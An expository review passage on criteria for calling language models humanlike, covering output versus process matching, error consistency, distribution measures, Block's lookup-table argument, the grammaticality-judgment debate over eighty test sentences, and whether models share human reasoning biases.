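# Output matching and process matching as criteria of humanlikeness in language models

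## Four ways a language model can match people

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Psychologists and computer scientists now routinely give these models psychological tests designed for people, including sentences to judge, reasoning puzzles, games about dividing money, and stories in which a character holds a false belief. Some researchers conclude from the results that a model is humanlike, while others conclude the opposite about the same model or a closely related one.

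Much of this disagreement comes from the word "humanlike", which covers two claims. Output matching means that a model answers or acts as people do, while process matching means that it arrives at the answer or action as they do. The difference matters most when somebody uses a human motive to explain or predict what a model does, because this assumes that something true of a person's internal workings is also true of the model's. Whether test results can support that assumption depends on which kind of matching they measure.

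### How models come to resemble people

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, they run the model over an enormous amount of human writing. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, to make the word the author wrote slightly more probable. The result, called a base model, continues any text roughly as similar texts continue. In the second stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good replies and reward the replies that human raters or automatic checks prefer, until it behaves as an assistant.

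A language model's output should resemble people's to some degree, because the training text contains people's opinions, their common mistakes, and often the published psychology tests themselves. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes this material as the traces of human thinking, such as finished papers, published code and edited images. Most of the abandoned drafts and failed attempts behind those products are missing from it, so the model gets a great deal of practice at producing the results of thinking but relatively little exposure to the thinking itself.

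Selection among models adds a further pressure, separate from any single model's training. Laboratories try out many designs and keep the ones that score well on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) compare this to natural selection and conclude that today's models have been optimised both by training and by this selection. They argue that a model that masters grammar therefore cannot settle the old debate about whether children need inborn biases to learn it, because engineers selected the model for mastering grammar. The same reasoning applies to other abilities. If people search hard for a system with humanlike results, they will probably find one whether or not it works like a human inside, so finding one is weak evidence about how it works.

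### The four criteria

Suppose the average person gets 80 questions right on a hundred-question quiz. A researcher who says that a model takes this quiz as people do could mean at least four things.

*Accuracy match* means the model gets about the same share of items right as people do. A model with 60 correct answers scores too low to match, and one with 97 scores too high.

*Error match* means that the model misses the same questions as people and gives the same wrong answers.

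*Population match* compares many answers from people and from the model to one question. If a thousand people split three ways, a thousand samples from a matching model split the same three ways in about the same proportions.

*Mechanism match* means that the internal steps that produce the model's answers correspond, at some stated level of detail, to the steps that produce people's answers. This criterion is a form of process matching, while the first three are forms of output matching.

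Matching people in any of these four ways is different from being as capable as they are. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, using the terms "human-level" and "human-like". A human-level system equals or exceeds human accuracy by any means, while a human-like system has similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of responses to people. The human-like system may well be less accurate than one that doesn't resemble people. They add that reproducing human error could be a defect in a system for proving theorems or predicting the shapes of proteins.

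Another problem with accuracy is that the answer key may not reflect how people answer. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on matters such as irony, moral permissibility and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. On average, the participants' responses agreed with the official label on 69.7% of trials. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. That test labels the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive", but participants rated it 69.4 out of 100 for supportiveness, though their ratings varied widely. Participants answered with sliders, whereas the benchmarks expect a choice between options, which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a model with a perfect score on these benchmarks would give a different answer from the participants about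 three times in ten.

### Counting shared mistakes

Two systems that are usually right will usually agree, simply because both are right. A measure of error match has to remove that agreement first. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did so for image recognition by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two raters. They call the result error consistency:

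$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if the systems' errors were independent. For systems with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, it equals $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

Suppose two systems each get 80 of 100 items right. If their errors are independent, the expected proportion of items that both get right or both get wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their actual agreement depends on how many items both get wrong.

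| Failures in common | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 12 | 72 | 12 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Accuracy matches perfectly in every row. Two unrelated systems would share four failures on average, so four shared failures are not evidence of similarity. Sharing none means the failures overlap less than chance would predict.

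Kappa records only whether each answer was right, so two systems that miss the same photograph agree even if one answers "dog" and the other "chair". It therefore measures whether systems fail on the same items, but not whether they fail in the same way, which error match also requires. A gap in accuracy also limits how high kappa can be. If people get 80 out of 100 items right and a model gets 95, kappa reaches only about 0.35 even when all five of the model's failures are among the people's twenty.

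In one of the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, observers classified pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average kappa between two people was 0.331, so a machine should be compared with that figure rather than with 1. The machines of 2020 fell far short of it. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, scored 0.068 against humans. CORnet-S, which was modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066, although it led a ranking of how well networks predict the firing of real neurons. The kappa between the two networks was 0.711. A network can therefore do very well on a comparison with the brain and still share hardly any human mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat the four criteria as successive levels.

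Newer systems have closed some of this gap. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with ten people at recognising objects from filled-in silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also reached the level of error consistency that humans have with one another. The other thirty had a median of 78% of that level. This was one task with 80 images, and silhouettes were already the condition in which the older networks came closest to people. Still, it shows that a model can have both superhuman accuracy and human error patterns, though most of the more accurate models in this test did not.

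### Comparing whole sets of answers

Many questions have no right answer, such as how much of a 100-dollar gift a person should pass on to a stranger. For these questions, researchers compare all the human answers with a set of samples from the model, and they need a number for how far apart the two sets are.

One such number is the Wasserstein distance. If each set of answers is a heap of sand spread along a line from 0 to 100, with the most sand over the most common answers, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. The work is the amount of sand in each portion multiplied by how far it moves, added up over all the portions.

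Suppose half of people give away nothing and half give 50, while the model gives 25 every time. Both averages are 25, so a study that compared averages would report a perfect match, even though no person gave 25. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 25, because every human answer would have to move by 25 to match the model's, either up from 0 or down from 50. A model that gave 0 on half its runs and 50 on the other half would have a distance of zero.

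The result also depends on the choice of measure. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, another common measure, compares how much probability two sets of answers place on the same options, but ignores how far apart the options are. In this example it takes its maximum value because the two sets have no answer in common. It would take the same value if the model always gave away all 100 dollars, whereas the Wasserstein distance would rise from 25 to 75. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is more suitable when answers have no natural order, such as favourite colours, but for sums of money it leaves out most of the information one wants.

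A good population match also doesn't show that a model behaves like any single person. Someone who gives away half on Monday will quite likely do so again on Tuesday. If a model's answers vary from run to run the way a crowd's answers vary from person to person, the model resembles the crowd as a whole but not any individual in it.

### The same function by different methods

The usual starting point for showing a mechanism match is a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information. For a system that sorts a list of names, the computational level describes what the system does, which is to put the names in alphabetical order. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and the form in which the system holds the information. The implementational level describes what physically carries out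 the sorting, such as a silicon chip or a clerk with index cards. Ying and colleagues point out that a machine could be humanlike at one of these levels but not the others.

Geirhos and colleagues also use sorting to show the limits of their own measure. Quicksort picks one name, divides the rest into those before it and those after it, and repeats this within each part. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half separately and then interleaves them. The two procedures take different steps but produce the same output for every list. By their argument, two systems that share no more errors than expected by chance are using different methods, but two systems that share many errors may still be using different methods. Some items, such as a badly blurred photograph, are hard for almost any method, so systems that work differently can fail on the same ones.

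The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn supplied the standard terms for distinguishing output matching from process matching. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) calls two theories "weakly equivalent" when they specify different mechanisms with the same input-output behaviour. Quicksort and Mergesort are weakly equivalent. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* lists three conditions for strong equivalence: two systems have the same input-output mapping, produce it by the same algorithm, and run that algorithm on the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic built-in operations. Computer arithmetic meets only the first condition when compared with human arithmetic. As Pylyshyn notes in *What is Cognitive Science?*, a computer gets the same sums as a student, but it adds in binary with special-purpose operations, which is very different from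 the method taught at school.

No language model is likely to meet strong equivalence in its literal sense, and Richardson and colleagues propose an intermediate grade. Pylyshyn himself allowed for comparisons at different levels of detail. A linguist who describes a speaker's grammar as 40 rules may be claiming only that the rules together pick out the right sentences, or that each rule corresponds to something separate in the speaker's head. Under the second claim, a 30-rule theory that picks out the same sentences is a rival, and at most one of the two is true. The definition of mechanism match includes the words "at some stated level of detail" because without them, the claim that a model reasons as people do would have no clear meaning.

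### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, argues that the distinction between output matching and process matching still matters however good the output match is. Block argues against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anybody might say to it. This view refines the Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

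Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Block imagines a large team of programmers writing down every one in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by asking each time what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It will reply sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the interrogator tries. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its clever remarks beforehand.

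Block's machine could not be built, because even if each of a thousand successive words allowed only two sensible continuations, it would have to store about 10^301 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. His argument requires the machine to be possible only in principle, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes the lack to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, a sufficiently thorough examination of behaviour would be enough to judge whether a system is intelligent.

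Block's machine shows that a match in conversational output, even a complete one, leaves open what produced it. This is not a verdict on language models. In reply to the objection that any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers, Block says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. A language model computes replies to questions that no one has asked before, from far fewer stored numbers than a table of conversations would need. Block also doesn't think that intelligence requires human machinery. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology works on quite different principles. He says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. A failed mechanism match therefore does not show that a model can't think.

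### What behaviour can show about process

Psychologists cannot directly observe the algorithm a person uses, so they have inferred nearly everything they know about mental processes from behaviour. They look especially at behaviour the task does not require, such as response time. Similarly, Quicksort and Mergesort produce identical outputs, but their running times can distinguish them, because a simple version of Quicksort slows down badly on a list that is already in order and Mergesort does not.

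Saul Sternberg's memory experiment of the 1960s works on the same principle. Participants memorised a few letters, then saw a single letter and pressed a button to say whether it was in the set. One hypothesis was that people run through the memorised letters and stop when they find a match. They would then search half the set on average before answering "yes" and all of it before answering "no", so each extra letter in the set should slow "no" about twice as much as "yes". The rival hypothesis was that people always search the whole set, so each extra letter should slow both answers equally. Sternberg found that it did. The answers alone, nearly all of them correct, could not have distinguished the two hypotheses. This kind of regularity is a *process signature*, a pattern in behaviour from which psychologists infer how a person is doing a task.

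Process signatures can distinguish people from machines even when their scores are similar. *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 people with three AI agents, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 30 short psychological tasks. On 13 tasks, the scores of people and agents did not differ detectably. The team then trained a classifier to tell human runs from machine runs by features such as whether a player repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss. On those 13 tasks, a classifier using only scores ranked a randomly chosen human run as more human than a randomly chosen machine run 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the process features, it did so 88% of the time. Some of that improvement must come from the number of features, since the classifier had several process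 features per task and only one score, but probably not all of it.

Yet switching after a loss is itself observable behaviour. What Rmus and colleagues call process is a finer description of output, and engineers can train a model on it like any other output. The same team did this by penalising a model during training for departing from the human averages on the process features. On the tasks used in training, the remaining gap was about half the size of the gap left by imitating people's individual choices (0.22 against 0.40, in standard deviations). On other tasks the advantage disappeared (0.66 against 0.62). The models had learned the process features without acquiring whatever produces them across tasks in people. Pylyshyn had anticipated this difficulty by imagining two theories that predict reaction times equally well, one because it contains an equation for them and the other because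 the times follow from the number of steps it takes. Psychologists would prefer the second, but they couldn't identify it from a table of predicted times.

The distinction between output and process is therefore more a scale of evidence than a division between two kinds of fact. An overall score rules out very few hypotheses about how a system works. The particular items the system fails, the spread of its answers, and the way it slows down as a task grows each rule out more. Evidence is stronger still when the researcher changes something and observes the effect. Pylyshyn's class notes describe a sealed box that emits single and double electrical pulses, nearly always in one order, except after a certain longer signal, when the order reverses. The box is sending English in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends French instead,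 the pattern disappears, even though the wiring is the same. A language model trained on a large part of everything people have written will show many regularities of this sort, which come from the text and reveal little about how the model works.

Researchers disagree about how far up the scale behavioural evidence can establish a match. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that neither processing times nor verbal reports can decide between rival computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state, so psychologists have to study the brain as well. Pylyshyn is more optimistic. He says that every science infers what it can't observe from what it can, and that confidence grows as different kinds of evidence converge. With a language model, researchers can avoid part of the problem because they can read the model's internal states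 and alter them one at a time. They can do very little of this with a person. A claim of mechanism match therefore tends to compare a process measured in the model with one that psychologists have inferred in people.

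## Two verdicts on how models judge eighty sentences

Two teams evaluated language models on the same eighty English sentences and reached opposite conclusions. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether the sentences were grammatical. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, they concluded that the answers contradict the claim that such models have humanlike language abilities. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) re-examined two of the three models and stated their conclusion in the title of their letter, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*.

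### Eighty sentences, ten times each

The eighty sentences cover eight grammatical phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Some of the errors are easy to miss. One phenomenon is center embedding, where a clause sits inside another clause, as in "The letter that the clerk who the manager hired lost was important." Without "lost", "the clerk" has no verb and the sentence is ungrammatical, but many readers don't notice. Another is anaphora, the link between a pronoun and the noun it stands for. One ungrammatical example begins "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves".

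Dentella and colleagues showed each model every sentence ten times, in random order, and asked, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. Eighty native speakers answered the same question by pressing one of two keys. Each person saw sentences testing only one phenomenon, so ten people judged each sentence, and each of them judged it ten times.

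The models' mean accuracy was 0.572 (guessing would give 0.5), and 74.7% of their answers were "yes". These figures imply that the models accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences and about two-thirds of the ungrammatical ones. Davinci3's answers were "yes" 89% of the time. People did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones.

The team measured stability by counting oscillations and deviations. An oscillation is a change from the previous answer to the same sentence, and a deviation is an answer that goes against the model's more frequent answer to that sentence. Five yeses followed by five noes contain one oscillation but five deviations. The models averaged 1.84 deviations per ten answers. When davinci2 judged ungrammatical sentences, its previous answer did not help predict its next one. People wavered less on ungrammatical sentences,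 and their answers became more stable as a sentence was repeated.

Dentella and colleagues required both accuracy and stability because a person who has learned a rule applies it every time. Either one alone is too easy to achieve. A machine that always says "yes" is perfectly stable and scores 50% on accuracy, and the team thought davinci3's relative stability came from its bias towards "yes". Stable wrong answers would have suggested that the model was following a rule, even a mistaken one. The team expected models to be at least as stable as people, since models don't get tired or distracted.

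That last expectation doesn't account for how a model produces an answer. The model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no", and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. If "yes" has a probability of 80%, two successive answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). At temperature zero the software always picks the likelier answer, so the answers never vary, although the model's knowledge of grammar is the same as before. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) makes this point about models that receive each question without earlier examples. Dentella and colleagues, who had used the default settings, reply that chance may vary the wording of an answer but shouldn't turn a yes into a no. That is a reasonable demand on a product, but whether a model meets it reveals little about the model's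 grammar.

Randomness does not explain the low accuracy, however. When the team counted only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85% and accuracy on ungrammatical sentences fell.

### Minimal pairs and surprisal

Hu and colleagues objected that the question tests both knowledge of grammar and knowledge of what "grammatically correct" means. Many people speak well but can't state a rule. The team therefore looked at the probabilities that the models assign to sentences in *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the grammatical feature under test. The foreman sentence, for example, is paired with a version that has "himself" in place of "themselves".

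The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability. Because a model predicts one word at a time, the surprisal of a sentence is a sum over its words:

$$\text{surprisal}(s) = -\log P(s) = -\sum_{n} \log P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "himself" a probability of 1/4 and "themselves" a probability of 1/16 after "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved". The two words have surprisals of 2 and 4 bits. The words before them are identical, so they add the same surprisal to both sentences. If the words that follow are about equally likely in both versions, the grammatical sentence has the lower total surprisal and the model gets the pair right.

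On this test the models scored at or near the maximum on every phenomenon except center embedding. People had also done badly on center embedding, with an accuracy of 47.1%, slightly below chance. This is not surprising, because Dentella and colleagues had taken those sentences from a 1999 experiment by Gibson and Thomas on how people come to accept complex ungrammatical sentences. People therefore lose points on one of the eight tests for making an ordinary human mistake.

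Hu and colleagues compared models and people sentence by sentence. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. This comparison is closer to error match than an overall score is, but a sizeable correlation would appear even if models and people disagreed completely about which ungrammatical sentences were worst, because grammatical sentences mostly have lower surprisal than their partners and people mostly accept them. The letter gives one correlation for all the sentences together, and neither team computed error consistency (kappa).

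In a simpler experiment in the same letter, Hu and colleagues gave the models the exact instructions that people had seen. The first team had told people to press C or N, but had let the models answer freely and then classified their replies. With the matching instructions, davinci3's bias towards "yes" disappeared, which suggests that the form of the question had caused it. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than people.

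Hu and colleagues count this last result as evidence that the models' grammar is humanlike. It is evidence of competence, but a model that outscores people does not match their accuracy.

### One answer key and a divided population

The accuracy figures all depend on an answer key written by experts, and people did not always agree with it. On anaphora, Hu and colleagues found that one group of participants followed the key while another accepted all the sentences, including the one about the foreman who "saved themselves". They point out that many English speakers use "themselves" for one person. They also found a 43% acceptance rate for sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which are ungrammatical according to the key. Dentella and colleagues had attributed most human errors to lapses such as fatigue or a wrong keypress, while allowing for some variation between speakers,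 but lapses alone would probably not sort people into two groups.

The participants who accepted every anaphora sentence gave the same pattern of answers that counted as a "yes" bias in the models. They were not just answering "yes" to everything, because everybody in the final sample had rejected the control sentence "Red is new door the". They may have had a more permissive grammar or linked "themselves" to the nearby "miners", but their answers are wrong under the answer key in either case.

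A divided population also creates a conflict between stability and population match. Suppose five of ten people always accept a sentence and the other five always reject it, so the acceptance rate is 50%. A model that answers independently each time can match that rate only by changing its answer half the time. A model as stable as these people would match only one of the two groups.

### Whether the comparison was fair

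In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argue that Hu and colleagues held models and people to different standards. People judged one sentence at a time, while the models had to rank two. Less than half of the material in the reanalysis came from the original study, because every sentence had to be paired with another. They also argue that if surprisal measures grammaticality, ungrammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and grammatical ones below it. The best threshold they found classified barely more sentences correctly than the models' answers had.

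| How the model's judgment is measured | Davinci2 | Davinci3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question about one sentence (Dentella and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Surprisal of one sentence, best threshold (Leivada and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Surprisal of two matched sentences (Hu and colleagues) | Near 1, except center embedding | Near 1, except center embedding |

The threshold argument fails as evidence that the models lack grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain why in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They treat the probability of a sentence as depending both on how likely anyone is to express its message, $m$, and on whether the writer makes an error, which happens with a small probability $\epsilon$. Approximately,

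$$\log P(\text{grammatical}) \approx \log P(m)$$

$$\log P(\text{ungrammatical}) \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \text{constant}$$

Both sentences in a matched pair have the same message, so $\log P(m)$ cancels and the penalty for the error remains. Between unrelated sentences, differences in the message can be much larger than the penalty. Suppose a commonplace message contributes 40 bits of surprisal, a strange one contributes 70, and a grammatical error adds 10. The commonplace sentence with an error then has a surprisal of 50, below the 70 of the correct but strange one. No surprisal threshold can separate the correct sentences from the incorrect ones across both pairs, even though the model penalises every error and assigns the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability. The message also affects surprisal in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, which assigns higher surprisal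 to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerges", since people rarely write about several moons.

The theory also predicted that the two sentences in a pair would have correlated probabilities, and that the gap between them would track the gap in people's ratings. Both predictions held in English and Chinese. The second result is better evidence of agreement with people than the 2024 correlations, because it compares the size of the gap across pairs. A third prediction, that agreement with people's ratings would weaken as pairs became less closely matched, held in English but not clearly in Chinese. On large English datasets the models got about 80% of pairs right, which is good but not near-perfect. When a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence were drawn at random from the whole pool, the grammatical one got the better score at most 75% of the time.

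Leivada and colleagues are right, though, that ranking two sentences is a different task from judging one. The people in the original experiment also had some help from comparison. Each saw five good and five bad sentences of one type, ten times over, and became more accurate as they went. But the sentences were not matched word for word, and nobody told them that one of two had to be wrong.

The reply's complaint about coding matters less. Told to answer C or N, a model wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues counted this as a correct C. A person would be unlikely to answer that way. But the first team's own follow-up, *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024), also found a newer model ahead of people. On four of the phenomena, ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time, against 76.1% for people. The model did better on grammatical sentences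 and worse on ungrammatical ones, and it changed its answer slightly more often than people did (12.5% against 9.6%). The sentences were already public, so they may have been in the model's training data. The team still concluded that models do not judge grammar as people do. That is correct on these measures, although the original complaint of near-chance accuracy no longer applied.

The two sides still disagree about what makes a test fair. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues say that a test should suit whatever takes it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence with a Rubik's cube. A model never trained on the word "grammatical" could have learned the rules of grammar and still fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this argument in 2023. They said that if defenders can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models,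 no result could count against the claim that models are humanlike.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. A model's failure to answer questions about a rule is only weak evidence that it has not learned the rule. Those answers must count, however, in judging whether the model behaves as people do, because answering the questions is the human behaviour being compared.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

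Newer models do much better when asked directly, at least on standard English examples. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) had models including GPT-4 rate sentences in two constructions that linguists have long used as evidence of hidden sentence structure. The models reliably distinguished grammatical versions from ungrammatical ones.

Models can also accept sentences that are marked as errors in the 2023 key. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* reports that GPT-4o rated "More dogs have been to the park than Charlie has" 6 out of 7. Linguists call this a comparative illusion, because it sounds fine until one tries to say what it means. Comparative illusions were one of the original eight phenomena.

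Models still have trouble with difficult grammar questions. *M-GATE* (2026) tested them on deliberately hard ones in many languages. Nearly all the models scored at or below chance in some languages, including Japanese and Polish, while most passed in Indonesian and Nepali. A model's accuracy in a given language typically differed by 0.22 between the best and worst of three runs, about twice what sampling noise would produce. The instability that Dentella and colleagues reported therefore persists.

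On other judgments about language, models now vary too little. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked how formal, careful or old the writers of tweets seemed, and found less variation across repeated answers from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet than across people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model gave the highest rating on every trial with the word "only", even at a temperature of 1. Its repeated answers were small variations on one judgment, whereas people interpret such sentences differently from one another. The model therefore fails on population match, and more stable answers would make the mismatch worse.

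Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* that claims about models' grammar need a method that doesn't rely on probabilities. Two teams have since tried one that uses a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence. They train a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical from those numbers alone.

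In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary sentences and on copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probes then separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in linguists' test sets better than probability did, without needing to compare paired sentences. They were worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so they were probably not just detecting how likely a sentence is.

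Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found a similar signal in 25 models, to varying degrees, and list the sentences from the original dispute among their materials. In one experiment, they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should have become much less accurate, but average accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points in any model. They consider the question of whether models can represent grammaticality settled and think researchers should now ask which distinctions models learn and how robustly.

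That answers much of the threshold argument, because the signal exists for single sentences. It does not yet establish a mechanism match. Accuracy was modest, averaging 66.6% in English for the successful probes in five of the strongest models. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it writes or answers. Li and Kim say that nobody yet knows how a sentence ends up on one side of the boundary or the other.

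Center embedding is the clearest difficulty that models and people share, and linguists have a detailed account of why people struggle with it. People know the rule but run out of working memory, so the sentences get harder with each level of nesting. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that no comparable explanation applies to models, since there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change what they do. Later evidence weakens that argument. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), six models answered questions about 360 center-embedded sentences and did worse as the nesting deepened. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were more accurate, although they still sometimes chose the plausible reading over the one the grammar requires. People also do worse with deeper nesting and better when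 they can work through the sentence, but this is only rough evidence of a shared process, since deep nesting is hard for almost any method.

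## Whether models make the reasoning mistakes people make

Logic problems are useful for testing whether models make the same errors as people, because people get many short ones wrong and often choose the same wrong answer. Psychologists have collected these mistakes for decades, so a researcher can check whether a model that fails a problem gives the wrong answer most common among people.

### Believable conclusions

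If all students read and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because those readers might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although the logic is identical. Psychologists call this a *content effect*, meaning that people reason better when their existing beliefs favour the logically correct answer. In one well-known experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

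In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether the content of a problem affects how well models reason about it. They tested five models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on new problems whose answers the models could not have memorised, and gave the same problems to people. On very easy inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were mostly right, and content made no detectable difference to accuracy. On syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), people and all five models did better when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. Most of this effect came from accepting believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises.

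A harder puzzle, the Wason selection task, shows four cards reading D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, since a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. People tend to choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Models also did better with realistic rules, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five.

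Two systems could match across conditions, both finding realistic rules easier, while failing on different problems, so Lampinen and colleagues also compared individual problems. Within each condition of the two simpler tasks, models tended to miss the problems that people missed, and they were less confident on problems that took people longer. On the card task, the mistakes differed. People mostly picked the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less often, and more often picked a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. This difference partly depends on scoring. The team corrected each answer's probability for how likely the answer was as text in general, and without the correction some models' errors looked more human.

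### Which wrong answer

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) made a more thorough comparison in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, using all 64 basic forms of syllogism. They tested Google's PaLM 2 models in four sizes and took human answers from an earlier experiment, in which 139 people chose between eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows".

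One form of syllogism has the premises that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. It follows that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists, but only 3% of human responses gave that conclusion. Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, which doesn't follow because chemists who aren't bakers could be artists.

Of the 64 forms, 27 have a valid conclusion other than "nothing follows". On these, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The team correlated how often people and models chose each of the eight conclusions on each of these forms. Unlike error consistency (kappa), this measure depends on which wrong answer a system gives. The correlation was fairly high for every model and highest for the second largest, which was also more accurate than people. A perfect logician would have correlated less well with people, because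 it would share their correct answers but none of their mistakes. The models also committed the three strongest human fallacies, in which people confidently agree on a wrong conclusion.

However, the models differed greatly from people on the other 37 forms, where the right answer is "nothing follows". The models almost never gave that answer. People are also reluctant to give it, but they do so far more often than the models did. A model that scored 75% on the 27 forms and zero on the 37 would be right on 32% of the whole set. The models' failure was partly due to the wording of the prompt, and the team found another procedure that could elicit the right answer. In the same study, Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, was about as accurate as people overall but made different errors, failing on some forms that people find easy.

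### Mistakes that appeared and then vanished

If the number of bats in a cave doubles every day and the cave is full after 60 days, on what day was it half full? The correct answer is day 59, though day 30 is tempting. For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 problems of this kind, modelled on a standard psychological test, and gave them to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4.

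| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smallest models mostly failed to understand the question (GPT-1 answered one problem with "a lot") and gave the tempting answer much less often than people did. Larger models began to give it, and the largest GPT-3 models gave it much more often than people did. ChatGPT almost never made the mistake. None of these models gave the tempting answer at the human rate.

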